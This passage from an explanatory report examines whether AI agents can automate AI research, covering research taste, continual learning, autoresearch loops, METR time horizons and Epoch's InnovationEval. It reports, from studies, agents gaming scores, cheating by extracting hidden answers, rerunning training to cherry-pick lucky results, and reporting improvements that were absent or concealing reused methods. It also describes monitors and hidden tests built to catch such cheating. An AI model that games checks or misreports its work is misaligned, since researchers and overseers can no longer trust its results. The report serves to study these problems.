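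| Monitoring a training run | Which odd readings are harmless and which are early signs of failure | Partly, since logs show what happened but not always why somebody stepped in |
| Deciding which experiment to run next | What has failed before, and what seems promising | The failures, yes. The sense of promise, only in part |
| Deciding whether to scale up a post-training recipe (a method for refining a model after its main training) | How far to trust a good result from a small test | Only in part, because there are few large runs to learn from |

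AI does well on the engineering tasks and badly on the decisions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) divides the work in almost the same way, into engineering and research, and counts overseeing training as engineering.

AI could reach level 5 on 55 of 60 research tasks (92%) and people would still control the direction and much of the pace of AI research, if the other five tasks were decisions about what to test. Denain and his colleagues point out that it is hard to know which tasks AI must master before progress speeds up sharply. Some tasks, such as writing a memo for colleagues, may become unnecessary if AI systems can share results in other ways. A list of tasks also leaves out the difficulty of combining them. Fine-tuning one small model is much easier than coordinating five projects in a million lines of code with no clear standard of success.

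### Why experts disagreed about the limit

The experts who met in July 2025 at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, disagreed about whether AI would ever master the decisions. Toner and colleagues report that one camp expected rapid progress towards highly automated research, while the other expected slower progress that would level off much earlier. The report describes four ways that events could unfold:

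- **Explosion.** AI does a growing share of the research, and the resulting speed-up helps to overcome each remaining obstacle. A 20% boost eventually becomes a tenfold one, then a hundredfold one.
- **Fizzle.** AI does a growing share of the research here too, but the results are too small to keep the acceleration going.
- **Amdahl's law.** AI automates activities such as coding but not others, such as devising new research programmes. The activities that remain hold back overall progress. (The name comes from a rule in computer science about speeding up only part of a system.)
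- **Expanding pie.** As AI takes over some activities, people keep finding that progress requires new contributions that AI can't yet make. Research may go very fast, but people stay central to it.

Unwritten knowledge could produce either of the last two outcomes. If taste is a fixed set of intuitions that models never acquire, Amdahl's law applies. If every new kind of model has quirks that only the people working with it understand, new unwritten knowledge will keep appearing, as in the expanding pie. A fizzle doesn't require any fault in the AI. Research could be fully automated and still slow down because good ideas had become harder to find.

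Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering at the bottom through conducting experiments and having ideas to strategy and leadership at the top. They knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. *TASTE* has since covered judging proposals, which is part of having good ideas. But better benchmarks may not settle the dispute early, because progress on the top rungs may not show up until shortly before full automation.

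### Does something else hold AI back?

Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, agreed with Patel that learning on the job is very useful. But in the reply that Mowshowitz reproduces, he argued that the lack of it is not the main problem for most useful tasks. In mid-2025, AI working alone couldn't match what a human software engineer could do in three hours. Greenblatt thought this was usually because the models were bad at acting over many steps or were confused, and that better memory would not have helped them much.

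Later progress supports him, at least for some software. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it completes half the time. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026) reports that the horizon was about 20 times longer for easily checked software tasks than for the standard collection of tasks from METR, a group that evaluates AI. Models made this progress without learning on the job. But for tasks picked at random from the internal work of AI companies, the horizon was shorter than for METR's collection. Patel would expect this, because internal tasks depend on local knowledge. However, these tasks may also be harder to check, so the comparison doesn't show that missing knowledge is the cause.

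Greenblatt also expects AI to automate AI research before it can learn as efficiently as the best people. A model may need many examples to learn what a person might learn from one mistake. An AI company can make up for this by collecting the examples, training a model once and running as many copies as it needs.

His other reason rests on an estimate that a human brain does the equivalent of about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations in a lifetime. He expected AI companies to be using 10^27 for a training run soon, which is about 3,300 lifetimes' worth. A model that learned as efficiently as a top human from that much computing would be vastly more capable than any person, so automating research seems to require less than that. The weak point is the supply of examples, because a company can run thousands of small experiments but not thousands of its largest training runs, where mistakes cost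 the most.

Patel's strongest evidence that models learn poorly is that companies spend so much on training them for particular tools and tasks. A commenter on the Dwarkesh Podcast site suggested that training on enough different tasks might teach models how to learn. The commenter proposed testing this by checking whether models with more varied training pick up unfamiliar tasks faster after release. If they don't, Patel is more likely to be right.

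### Notes, long memories and private training

Notes can replace learning on the job when someone can write the knowledge down. Suppose a research team has 1,000 reports on past experiments, each about 1,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and pieces of words that a model processes), for a total of about a million tokens. According to Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* (January 2026), several companies already had models that could take in one to two million tokens at once. Such a model could read every report before proposing an experiment, which most new employees would not do.

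One researcher who replied to Patel on the Dwarkesh Podcast site wants to take this much further and treat an AI's whole working life as a single session. The researcher, who had worked on the problem for almost three years, also listed the obstacles. Everything a software engineer reads in a career might be a million times longer than a million-token session. In a standard model, the computing needed to produce each token grows with the amount of text before it, so a session a million times as long would need roughly a trillion times as much computing. Worse, the benefit of adding examples soon tapers off.

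Tests suggest that models aren't yet good at building skill from notes. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) describes EBR-bench, in which models repeatedly play a long strategy board game and can improve only by managing the information they carry forward. They play fairly well from the start but have shown little or no improvement with practice.

Baig and colleagues found something similar with research taste. They gave models examples of the researchers' earlier judgements along with the scoring guide. The examples raised GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy from 48% to 54% but lowered Opus 5's from 51% to 41%. The models' explanations often relied on shortcuts, such as which techniques a particular researcher tended to like. A new colleague might start with the same shortcuts but would presumably stop relying on them. For now, notes seem to work well for passing on the result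 of a failed experiment but poorly for passing on taste.

An AI company can also train a model on its own code, experiment logs and internal discussions. Toner and colleagues say the leading companies have a substantial advantage in collecting data about AI research but may struggle to get equally good data about other industries. They conclude that a company could conceivably automate its own research and still lack the data to make its models useful elsewhere. That would reverse Erdil and Barnett's order of automation.

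This weakens Patel's point about the cost of training models for local tasks. Suppose that adapting a model to one workplace costs $1 million. That is $100,000 per person for a biology lab with ten staff, far too much for help with recognising macrophages, but only $1,000 per person for an AI company with 1,000 researchers, and every AI agent working alongside them benefits too. Other firms can still adapt models to some extent. Google, for instance, lets customers adapt its Gemini models by adding a small set of trainable weights, the numbers that store what a model has learned. But Transformer reports that this technique suits small updates and can't handle larger changes in skill.

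Company records have gaps too. If a senior researcher talks a colleague out of an experiment over lunch, nobody logs the conversation, which may have contained the judgement a model needs. The records also go out of date when researchers move to a new kind of model. Frequent retraining would help with the second problem, because a model retrained every two months would only need notes on what had happened since. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, described a similar path in his reply to Patel, with companies adding new training every week and eventually every day, based increasingly on experience from real work.

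### Continual learning in 2026

A model that updated its own weights as it worked would need fewer of these substitutes. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting, in which training a network on something new overwrites what it learned earlier. Companies therefore freeze a model's weights before release. A chatbot that appears to remember a user is usually looking up saved text.

Some people at the leading companies expected continual learning to be solved soon. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Google had already published two promising designs. Titans adds a small memory module that changes its own weights when something surprising happens, while the main model stays frozen. Nested Learning divides a model into layers that change quickly, to absorb new information, and layers that change slowly, to preserve old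 information.

Experts quoted in Transformer were less impressed. Bing Liu, a computer scientist who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said that Nested Learning probably just made a model forget a little less. Google's demonstration model had at most 1.3 billion parameters (weights), compared with an estimated trillion for Gemini 3 Pro. Google also hadn't tested whether the model could acquire new skills in real settings, the ability that matters most for a job.

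Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, was more relaxed about this in a February 2026 interview with Patel. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel’s 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he expects learning within a session to fall somewhere between a person's short-term and long-term learning. If he is right, AI might do many jobs well without ever learning quite as people do. The results from EBR-bench and *TASTE* suggest that AI still needs to improve.

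Patel's forecasts allowed for partial progress. In June 2025 he gave even odds that by 2032 AI would learn any white-collar job as easily as a person does. In December he predicted that AI companies would release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would count as progress, but that reaching human level could take another five to ten years. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, published in August 2026, he still wrote about continual learning as something to come, and still held that AI couldn't do whole jobs as well as people if it could carry only notes from one session to the next.

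One of the August predictions implies a further advantage for AI companies. Running a model is efficient only when many requests share the same weights at the same time. Patel puts the ideal number at more than 2,400 for DeepSeek V3, a Chinese model, and estimates that one person using a private version might need over a hundred times as much computing for each request. If continual learning means that every organisation needs its own constantly changing version, only big organisations will be able to run one efficiently. An AI company with thousands of agents at work would easily have enough requests, so it could have a model that learns from its research every day, while a small law firm kept correcting the same mistakes.

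## Does checkable feedback make up for unreliable AI in research?

An AI that makes mistakes can still do useful research if something catches the mistakes in time. Suppose a task has 20 steps, the AI gets each step right 95% of the time, and a single error ruins the result. The AI will complete the task 36% of the time (0.95^20). If a checker catches every error and the AI can retry each step once, a step fails only if both attempts fail, which happens 0.25% of the time (0.05 × 0.05). The same AI will then complete the task 95% of the time (0.9975^20).

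Real checkers help less than this. If the checker misses half the errors, the task succeeds 59% of the time. The success rate is about the same (60%) if the checker catches every error, but half of the second attempts also fail, as they might if the AI has misunderstood the task.

In many business tasks, nobody notices an error until a customer complains. An AI that answers questions about insurance might misread an exclusion and mislead hundreds of people before the insurer refuses one of their claims. The complaint would come months after the error, and the insurer couldn't tell from it which step went wrong. The same unreliability can therefore do far more damage at the insurer than in a laboratory that tests each change within minutes.

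### Practice on tasks with checkable answers

Checkable feedback also helps AI companies make their models more reliable through reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task many times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the choices that led to high scores more likely. If a model solves a coding problem in 4 of 16 attempts, the company can train it to act more as it did in those 4 and less as it did in the other 12, without anyone writing out a solution. A contract negotiation is harder to train on this way, because the score might take months to arrive and the company couldn't run the same negotiation 16 times.

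Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that models become good at whatever they get to practise. He describes AI progress as piecemeal. One supplier of training tasks reports that an engineer spends a week building each task to fix a single weakness in a leading model. On this view, models should improve fastest where checking is easy. That fits the 20-fold advantage Redwood Research reported on easily checked software tasks, and AI's success on large mathematical proofs, where a program can verify every line.

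But checkable feedback may not fully explain why models are good at coding. Reed himself points out that code is unusual because the internet contains the work itself, whereas for most jobs it contains only descriptions and advice. So models would probably be better at coding than at negotiation even without reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning can also teach models to pass a test without solving the problem. If a test accepts a program that simply prints the expected answer, training will make models more likely to write such programs.

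Many AI research tasks have scores. *AutoResearch-RL* (2026) treats research on training small language models as one long reinforcement learning problem, in which each code change is an action and the trained model's score is the reward. Stopping unpromising experiments early made the system's use of experiments up to 2.4 times as efficient.

### Autoresearch and its successors

The best-known system of this kind is *autoresearch* (2026), which Andrej Karpathy, one of OpenAI's founding employees, released in March. In it, an AI agent improves the training of a small language model by editing a single file of code, using the keep-or-discard loop described earlier. The score is how well the model predicts text it didn't train on. Each run lasts five minutes on a single GPU, the kind of chip AI companies use for training.

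A person writes only the instructions, and the agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 in a night. The agent isn't allowed to change the data or the scoring code, because it could improve its score by making the test easier.

Karpathy tried the system on nanochat, his own training code, which he had already tuned by hand. *'The Karpathy Loop'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements, so about 97% of the experiments produced nothing worth keeping. That failure rate was tolerable because most failures took only five minutes of computing, but it wouldn't be for a business that had to try every idea on its customers.

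The improvements also worked on a model with twice as many layers. nanochat's *Leaderboard* gives the time needed to train a model as good as GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. The changes cut that time by 11%, from 2.02 hours to 1.80. Some of the changes corrected oversights. Schmid's *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* mentions a missing multiplier that left the model's attention too spread out, and a component that Karpathy had not regularised (regularisation is a standard way to stop a model from fitting its training data too closely).

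Critics told Karpathy that he had rediscovered AutoML, the automated search for better model designs that companies had used for years. He replied that older systems were far weaker because they couldn't write arbitrary code or learn from earlier experiments. Both sides have a point, because his system runs the same kind of search loop as AutoML but uses an AI that can do these things.

*Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a more ambitious system, AIDE², which applies the loop to the research agent itself. AIDE², built by the company Weco AI, rewrites the code around a model, including the rules for choosing what to try next and for managing memory, but leaves the model unchanged. It then tests the rewritten agent on a set of AI research tasks with a fixed budget, and keeps the rewrite only if the results improve on data that the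 agent couldn't see.

In eight days, AIDE² proposed 99 rewrites and kept seven. On four benchmarks not used for selection, the final agent matched or beat one that Weco's engineers had developed over two years. One of these benchmarks, weather forecasting, was unlike any of the selection tasks. Two further runs kept only two and four rewrites, so progress varies a lot from run to run.

These systems mostly refine what already exists. The AI company Prime Intellect had agents compete on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. After about 10,000 runs, the agents reached the target in 2,930 training steps, 2% fewer than the human record of 2,990. They were very good at adjusting settings and combining methods. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) reports improvements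 to three training programs. These also came from known techniques, and none was as new as the original Transformer.

Refinements can still add up to a large gain. METR (2026) classified all 77 records set in the speedrun between May 2024 and March 2026, which together made training 31 times faster. Shallow and moderately difficult ideas accounted for about a 21-fold speed-up. Four of the records are credited to a person and an AI system together, and all four ideas were shallow or moderately difficult. One of these systems also found that the code had been ignoring a setting, an error people had missed for months. METR cautions that four records are too few to show that AI has shallower ideas than people, and that the records leave out failed attempts.

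### Lucky ideas and lucky runs

A loop that keeps whatever scores well will keep some bad ideas. Suppose 5 out of 100 ideas are good, and a test passes 90% of good ideas and 10% of bad ones. On average, it will pass 4.5 good ideas (0.9 × 5) and 9.5 bad ones (0.1 × 95). Only 32% of the ideas that pass are good (4.5/14), even though the test is right 90% of the time.

Testing the 14 successful ideas again helps a lot and takes only 14 extra runs. If the second result is independent of the first, about four good ideas and one bad one will pass both tests, so 81% of the ideas that pass both are good. But repeating the test only filters out bad ideas that passed by chance, not those that pass every time because they exploit a quirk of the test.

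Luck matters because training involves randomness, so two identical runs rarely get the same score. If somebody runs the same program ten times and reports only the best score, that score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations (the usual measure of how much scores vary) better than a typical run's.

Karpathy recorded seven training runs of the same nanochat model, with scores on a collection of tests ranging from 0.251 to 0.268. Four runs beat the target of 0.2565 and three didn't, so an agent that ran the program once could easily have reached the wrong conclusion. Karpathy relied on the average of all seven. Nanochat's notes recommend the text-prediction score, which *autoresearch* uses, as a less noisy guide to small improvements.

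AI agents can repeat runs themselves to check whether an improvement is due to chance. In an experiment in *Large Discovery Models* (2026), an agent reran its best design to estimate how much the score varied by chance. Once further improvements were no bigger than that variation, it began repeating runs before trusting an improvement. Agents can also use repetition to deceive. In a test reported in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 reran nearly identical training to make weak methods look better.

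### Small models and large ones

Experiments on small models give quick feedback, but AI companies want to improve large models. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) shows how much results on the two can differ. The researchers gave nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 the open AI safety problem of training a strong model using only a weaker model's unreliable answers. They scored the results on a scale where 0 means the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 means it does as well as if it had trained on correct answers.

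Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, for about $18,000. The researchers then tried another of the agents' good ideas, which had scored 0.78, on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production training system. The idea improved performance by half a point, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers suspect they applied it badly, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data used to develop them.

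Later results were better. In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude had found ways to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour in small models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The best methods worked on tests that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. Claude Sonnet 5 also tried to improve the safety of an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8, and within 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap between that version's safety score and a perfect score. The version that Anthropic released had closed 72%.

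So gains don't always vanish at larger scale, but 4.7 times is a modest increase. The models in the NanoGPT speedrun have 124 million parameters, and one with 100 billion is about 800 times larger. Some ideas do still work in much larger models. Muon, a training method that first appeared in the speedrun, later helped to train the large Chinese models Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5.

Small tests can also reject ideas that would have worked at a larger scale. METR cites research showing that the biggest gains in efficiency have come from innovations whose benefits grow with scale. Wen and colleagues found that some approaches failed on their small models but might succeed on more capable ones. A loop that discards every idea without an immediate benefit could throw away the most valuable ones, and repeating the small experiment wouldn't reveal the mistake.

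### When the score stops measuring what matters

Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The agents in Wen and colleagues' study exploited their scores in several ways. Some trained many copies of a model that differed only by chance, kept the one that scored best and built on it. Others worked out hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether their score rose. On a mathematics task, agents found that the most common answer was usually right, and scored well by choosing it instead of solving the research problem. The researchers had tried to make the tests hard to cheat but had not predicted any of these tricks.

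Hidden tests are the usual defence against gaming the score. *Beneath the Diff* (2026) adds tests of the same ability that use different material, plus a final set that no part of the loop reads. A real improvement should carry over to these tests, unlike a trick that suits only one. AIDE² also selected agents on hidden scores, and the share of its attempts that gamed the score on an unrelated task fell from 55% to 32%, although nobody had selected for honesty. The agent that Weco's engineers built gamed the score in 39% of its attempts.

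Another defence is to monitor how the agents work. Anthropic had Claude Opus 4.8 read about 1,600 records of Anthropic's safety experiments, and it found attempted cheating in 39 of them (2.4%). That rate is reassuring only if Opus 4.8 caught most of the attempts. Anthropic thinks it did, because the model being monitored still tends to reveal such attempts in its written reasoning, but warns that future models may not.

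Hidden tests and monitors can show that an agent did not cheat to get its score, but the score may still measure the wrong thing. Anthropic notes that some kinds of misbehaviour are too rare or too recent for any benchmark to exist. Its agents also had to avoid damaging a model's other abilities, but the researchers could check only the abilities they had thought to measure.

Some research questions have no quick test, such as whether a company should spend the next six months on memory or on reasoning, or whether a strange result is a bug or a discovery. Another AI could judge such questions, but it is a poor substitute for a test if it shares the blind spots of the AI doing the work. The AI judge of freelance projects, for example, was too generous.

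Wen and colleagues argue against worrying too much about this. They suggest that if only results matter, research may need a wide variety of ideas more than it needs taste. When an experiment takes very little time and compute, a team can try both elegant and inelegant ideas and keep whichever scores better. This argument works for their problem, where each training run took less than two hours, but not for an experiment that occupies thousands of chips for a month. Even in their study, the agents did much better when the researchers gave each one a different research direction to start from. Without those directions, the agents soon converged on a few similar ideas.

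### How much checking costs

Work that passes a quick automatic check often still needs a more laborious one. The SWE-bench Verified benchmark has AI fix reported problems in open-source software and uses automatic tests to decide whether each fix works. METR (2026) asked four maintainers, the people who decide which changes go into a project, to review 296 AI-written fixes, nearly all of which had passed the tests. The maintainers didn't know which fixes came from AI.

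The maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI fixes that passed the tests. This figure is adjusted for their inconsistency, since they accepted only 68% of the human fixes that the projects had adopted. Sometimes they objected to the code's style, but in other cases the fix broke something else or didn't solve the problem. The tests seldom rejected valid fixes in METR's sample, though OpenAI has warned that tests written for one solution can reject other valid ones.

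The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and unlike a human programmer, the AI had no chance to revise its work after criticism. METR doesn't claim to have found a lasting limit on what AI can do. The result applies unevenly to AI research. Untidy code matters little in an experiment that somebody will run once and delete, but code that passes its tests without doing its job could make a useless idea look like a breakthrough.

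Even a fully automatic check can use more computing than the work it checks. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, measured the tokens that AI agents used while trying to improve themselves over a series of software tasks. The agents changed only their notes, skills or surrounding code, not the models' weights. In three of the methods studied, checking whether a change helped took between 74.8% and 93.6% of all the tokens used for self-improvement.

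All three methods used more tokens to improve the agent than to do the tasks themselves. On one set of 89 tasks, a method called EvoSkill used 497 million tokens to retest its old skills and 182 million to do the tasks. A much simpler method kept a short page of notes and revised it after failures, but never tested whether the revisions helped. It did at least as well as all three and used about two-thirds fewer tokens in total.

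This is a warning against checking everything, but checking is more worthwhile when people use an improvement many times. If each of Karpathy's 700 experiments took five minutes on one GPU, as in the public version of *autoresearch*, the search used 58 GPU-hours. The resulting program saves 0.22 hours on eight GPUs, or about 1.8 GPU-hours, each time somebody trains the larger model, so it takes about 33 training runs to save as much compute as the search used. If the same 11% saving held for a run of ten million GPU-hours, it would save 1.1 million GPU-hours in that run alone.

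Establishing that it does hold may require large test runs, which compete with other research for experiment compute. Srikanth and colleagues, for example, couldn't tell whether an agent improved by AIDE² was also better at improving other agents, which would make progress speed up. Their results were noisy, and repeating the experiment enough times was too expensive.

### Where the advantage applies

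Some businesses also have quick, trustworthy scores. Tobias Lütke, the chief executive of Shopify, reported a 19% gain after *autoresearch* spent a night improving a model on company data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents built software for matching recordings of Quran recitation to the text. The best version did about ten times better on unseen data than the version engineers had refined over months, and replaced it in the product. Disappointing results from businesses like these would therefore be a much worse sign for AI research than disappointing results from an insurer's help desk.

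Within AI research, the advantage varies from task to task. The ratings below are a judgement based on the evidence above.

| Part of AI research | Available check | Does it make up for unreliable AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Making code faster without changing its output | Run both versions and compare them | Yes, almost entirely |
| Improving the training of small models | A score within minutes, with repeats to rule out luck | Yes, mostly |
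| Improving a model's behaviour on a benchmark | Hidden tests, and monitoring for cheating | Partly, since the benchmark may miss what matters |
| Deciding whether a change will help the largest models | A few slow and expensive training runs | Only a little |
| Choosing questions and interpreting surprising results | The judgement of experienced researchers | Hardly at all |

Checkable feedback is therefore strong evidence that AI will speed researchers up, good evidence that it will run some projects alone, and weak evidence that it will replace researchers entirely. Companies can move work up the table by inventing better tests, and Wen and colleagues expect inventing them to become the main constraint on research in their field. But a test is only useful if it measures the right thing, and researchers can't tell from a score whether it does.

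## Can AI agents carry a research project from start to finish?

Checkable feedback helps an agent with a single experiment, but a research project is a long series of experiments that depend on one another. An agent that gets a trustworthy score every five minutes can still spend two weeks on the wrong question, or forget why it gave up an approach a few days earlier. Companies often complain that AI loses track of its work like this, although agents did no worse on the longer freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. Several groups have now let agents work on long technical projects for days on their own, with very mixed results.

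### How long a task can AI complete?

The best-known measure is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR has over a hundred tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and pays experienced professionals to do most of them to find out how long they take. An AI agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the predicted chance is 50%.

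An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though the agent itself usually finishes several times faster. That success rate is an average, and it varies widely between tasks. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

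METR also requires the parts of each task to depend on one another. A thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. Debugging a complex system can be a single long task, because each repair reveals problems that make sense only to someone who remembers the earlier repairs. The time horizon therefore partly measures how well an agent stays coherent over a long task, though long tasks may also be harder for other reasons.

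In March 2026 METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours, or two working days. It couldn't tell how much longer the horizon was, because it considers its measurements unreliable above 16 hours. METR (2026) had warned in January that few of its tasks were still too hard for the latest models, even after it enlarged the set.

The estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol is even less certain, because Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) puts Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours if cheating counts as failure, 71 hours if the cheated attempts are left out, and more than 270 hours if cheating counts as success. Even the lowest figure has a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours. METR doesn't consider any of these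 numbers robust. It concluded, partly from other test scores from OpenAI, that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and would not make fully automated AI research possible.

Few employers want a worker who fails half the time, and a model's horizon at 80% success is much shorter than its horizon at 50%. Suppose that a model's odds of success halve whenever the task gets twice as long. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would have odds of 2 to 1 on eight-hour tasks and 4 to 1, or 80%, on four-hour tasks. It would reach 99% only on tasks of about ten minutes. Real success rates can fall faster or more slowly as tasks get longer. METR says the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, which suggests that needing higher reliability delays the point at which AI becomes useful but doesn't rule it out.

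The tasks are also tidier than most work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring. The people timed on them were new to each problem, so a two-hour task takes a new employee two hours and probably takes an experienced one less. In METR's other studies, agents did worse on messier tasks and much worse when someone judged their work as a whole instead of running an automatic test.

If a research paper takes one person 512 hours, or about three months, that length is five doublings beyond a 16-hour horizon. METR's horizons double roughly twice a year, according to Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), so models would reach 512 hours in about two and a half years. But METR's task set contains nothing close to a three-month project, and a model that completed well-defined three-month tasks half the time might still be bad at research. Epoch AI has since tried a more direct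 test.

### An attempt to match a human paper

In October 2026, Owen and Bye published the first results of Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which tests whether an AI agent can make a discovery as good as one in a recent human paper. They chose a paper on Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a training method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had never seen the paper and had no internet access. Each had to invent a post-training method that beat a strong existing one, which meant coming up with ideas, writing the code, running the experiments and deciding what to try next. Each had 3,000 GPU-hours, enough to run eight GPUs for about 16 days.

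Neither agent came close to matching SDPO's improvement over the existing method. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of it, apparently by copying earlier techniques it had access to. Sol's method also made training much slower. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times, and counted only the part of the method that fell within the task, the figure dropped to 15%. Fable 5 made no improvement, though it reported one.

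Both models reran near-identical training and deliberately reported the lucky results. Fable 5 described its reruns at the time as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). Its final report mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's report didn't mention its own at all. Both reports described the new methods in detail, although these did little, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

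Failing to match SDPO doesn't by itself show that the agents are bad at research. People publish the ideas that work and drop many that don't, so most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours would probably also fail to find something as good. The percentages also come from a single paper, and a different one might have given very different results. Epoch AI plans to repeat the test with other papers.

Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, fell short of the SDPO paper even though they had probably seen it in training and so didn't need to invent anything. Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. It searched the code it was given for "SDPO" but never mentioned the method in its report. Fable 5.1 started to build SDPO, gave up after several negative experiments, and then presented a change that contributed little as its main innovation. Fable 5 fell short even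 when Owen and Bye gave it the full paper. The researchers conclude that AI still has trouble both coming up with ideas and carrying them out.

The agents went wrong when their experiments gave disappointing results. Fable 5.1 abandoned a method that works, and the two earlier models used computing power on reruns they couldn't learn anything from. Very little of this looks like forgetting. To stay on course for weeks, an agent has to remember the plan, but it also has to keep pursuing the real aim when progress stops.

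### Where in the project does AI struggle?

AI does much better when it is given the question and doesn't have to write the code. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested models as researchers on eight open-ended problems in AI research. The model designed an experiment, a separate coding agent ran it and reported back, and the model decided what to try next. This continued for up to 40 GPU-hours or five days. On each problem, Sherburn compared the models with the best attempt by a human expert from a pool of 24.

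The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, needed 2.3 times less experiment compute than the experts to reach the same score, so it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match an expert who used 40. The 95% confidence interval runs from 1.15 to 4.37, so the advantage could be slight. The model's attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts'. The leading models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have doubled much more slowly, every 14.6 months.

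This is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI can't keep a line of research going, because Opus 5.5 chose experiments, interpreted them and built on them for days. But it worked with about a seventy-fifth of InnovationEval's computing budget and didn't have to choose the problem or debug the code. It is also a newer model than Fable 5, so part of the difference may come from improvements in the models.

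Results get worse again when agents have to do more of the project themselves. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents could do the engineering but struggled with other critical parts of the research. MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) identifies the main model as Claude Opus 4.8, and a check with GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra reproduced the failures. In a November 2026 test described in Radar Digital's *FrontierML*, agents had 12 hours on powerful GPUs for each of 25 machine learning problems and had to devise both the experiments and the measures of success. All five models fell below the target. More computing power may not fix this, since *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (2026) found that compute was not the bottleneck for its agents.

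A similar split appears outside AI research. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) compared models' work with the published work of a leading political scientist. The newest models designed better studies than he had, but mostly failed to pick better questions.

### Projects that held together for weeks

The most impressive long projects by AI agents have been in mathematics. In August 2026, dozens of Claude agents formalised a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Formalising a proof means rewriting it in a language, such as Lean, in which a computer can check every step. Anthropic reports that the agents took 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved about 29,500 intermediate theorems. Mathematicians had expected the job to take years.

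The early attempts failed in the same way companies complain about. After some initial success, the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026) adds that the agents forgot which results depended on which and duplicated each other's work.

Anthropic mostly solved the problem in the Fermat project by giving the agents better records. It moved them to Prove2Me, a platform developed at Columbia University that keeps a shared graph linking each theorem to the smaller statements needed to prove it. An agent that had lost track of the proof could look up which statements were still unproved and work on one of them. Poor notes may also explain why the discount returned in Claude's office shop.

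The agents also checked each other's work. Lean can confirm that a proof is correct, but it can't detect a false statement before an agent spends a day trying to prove it. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, a log of the project, describes how one agent approved a false lemma on the last day and another found a counterexample before anyone tried to prove it. Claude chose most of the log's excerpts itself, so they may make the teamwork look better than it was.

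Whether this counts as an 11-day task is debatable. The agents produced about six billion tokens, or roughly 200,000 for each theorem, so an agent could probably prove a typical theorem within a single session. Under METR's rule, a task isn't really long if people could easily divide it among themselves. The theorems did have to fit together, but the graph stored much of what the agents would otherwise have had to remember. The finished proof supports this, since about two in five of its theorem statements repeat, word for word, a statement from another file, and one basic lemma appears in over 300 files. Repetition does little harm in a proof, but a laboratory whose agents kept repeating old experiments would waste a lot of compute.

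Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes an even larger project. The classification of finite simple groups lists all the basic building blocks of finite symmetry, and some 100 mathematicians wrote its original proof, which fills about 15,000 pages. The company Axiom Math formalised it in 24 days, producing 43.1 million lines of Lean. Here the plan was partly wrong. The work exposed 34 notable departures from the published arguments that somebody had to resolve, and one of them required a different route to an important theorem. Resolving such problems is closer to research than following a correct proof, but Axiom's staff were directing the agents, so the project is weak evidence that agents could have repaired the plan alone.

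People contributed different things to each project:

| Project | What people supplied at the start | Direction during the work |
|---|---|---|
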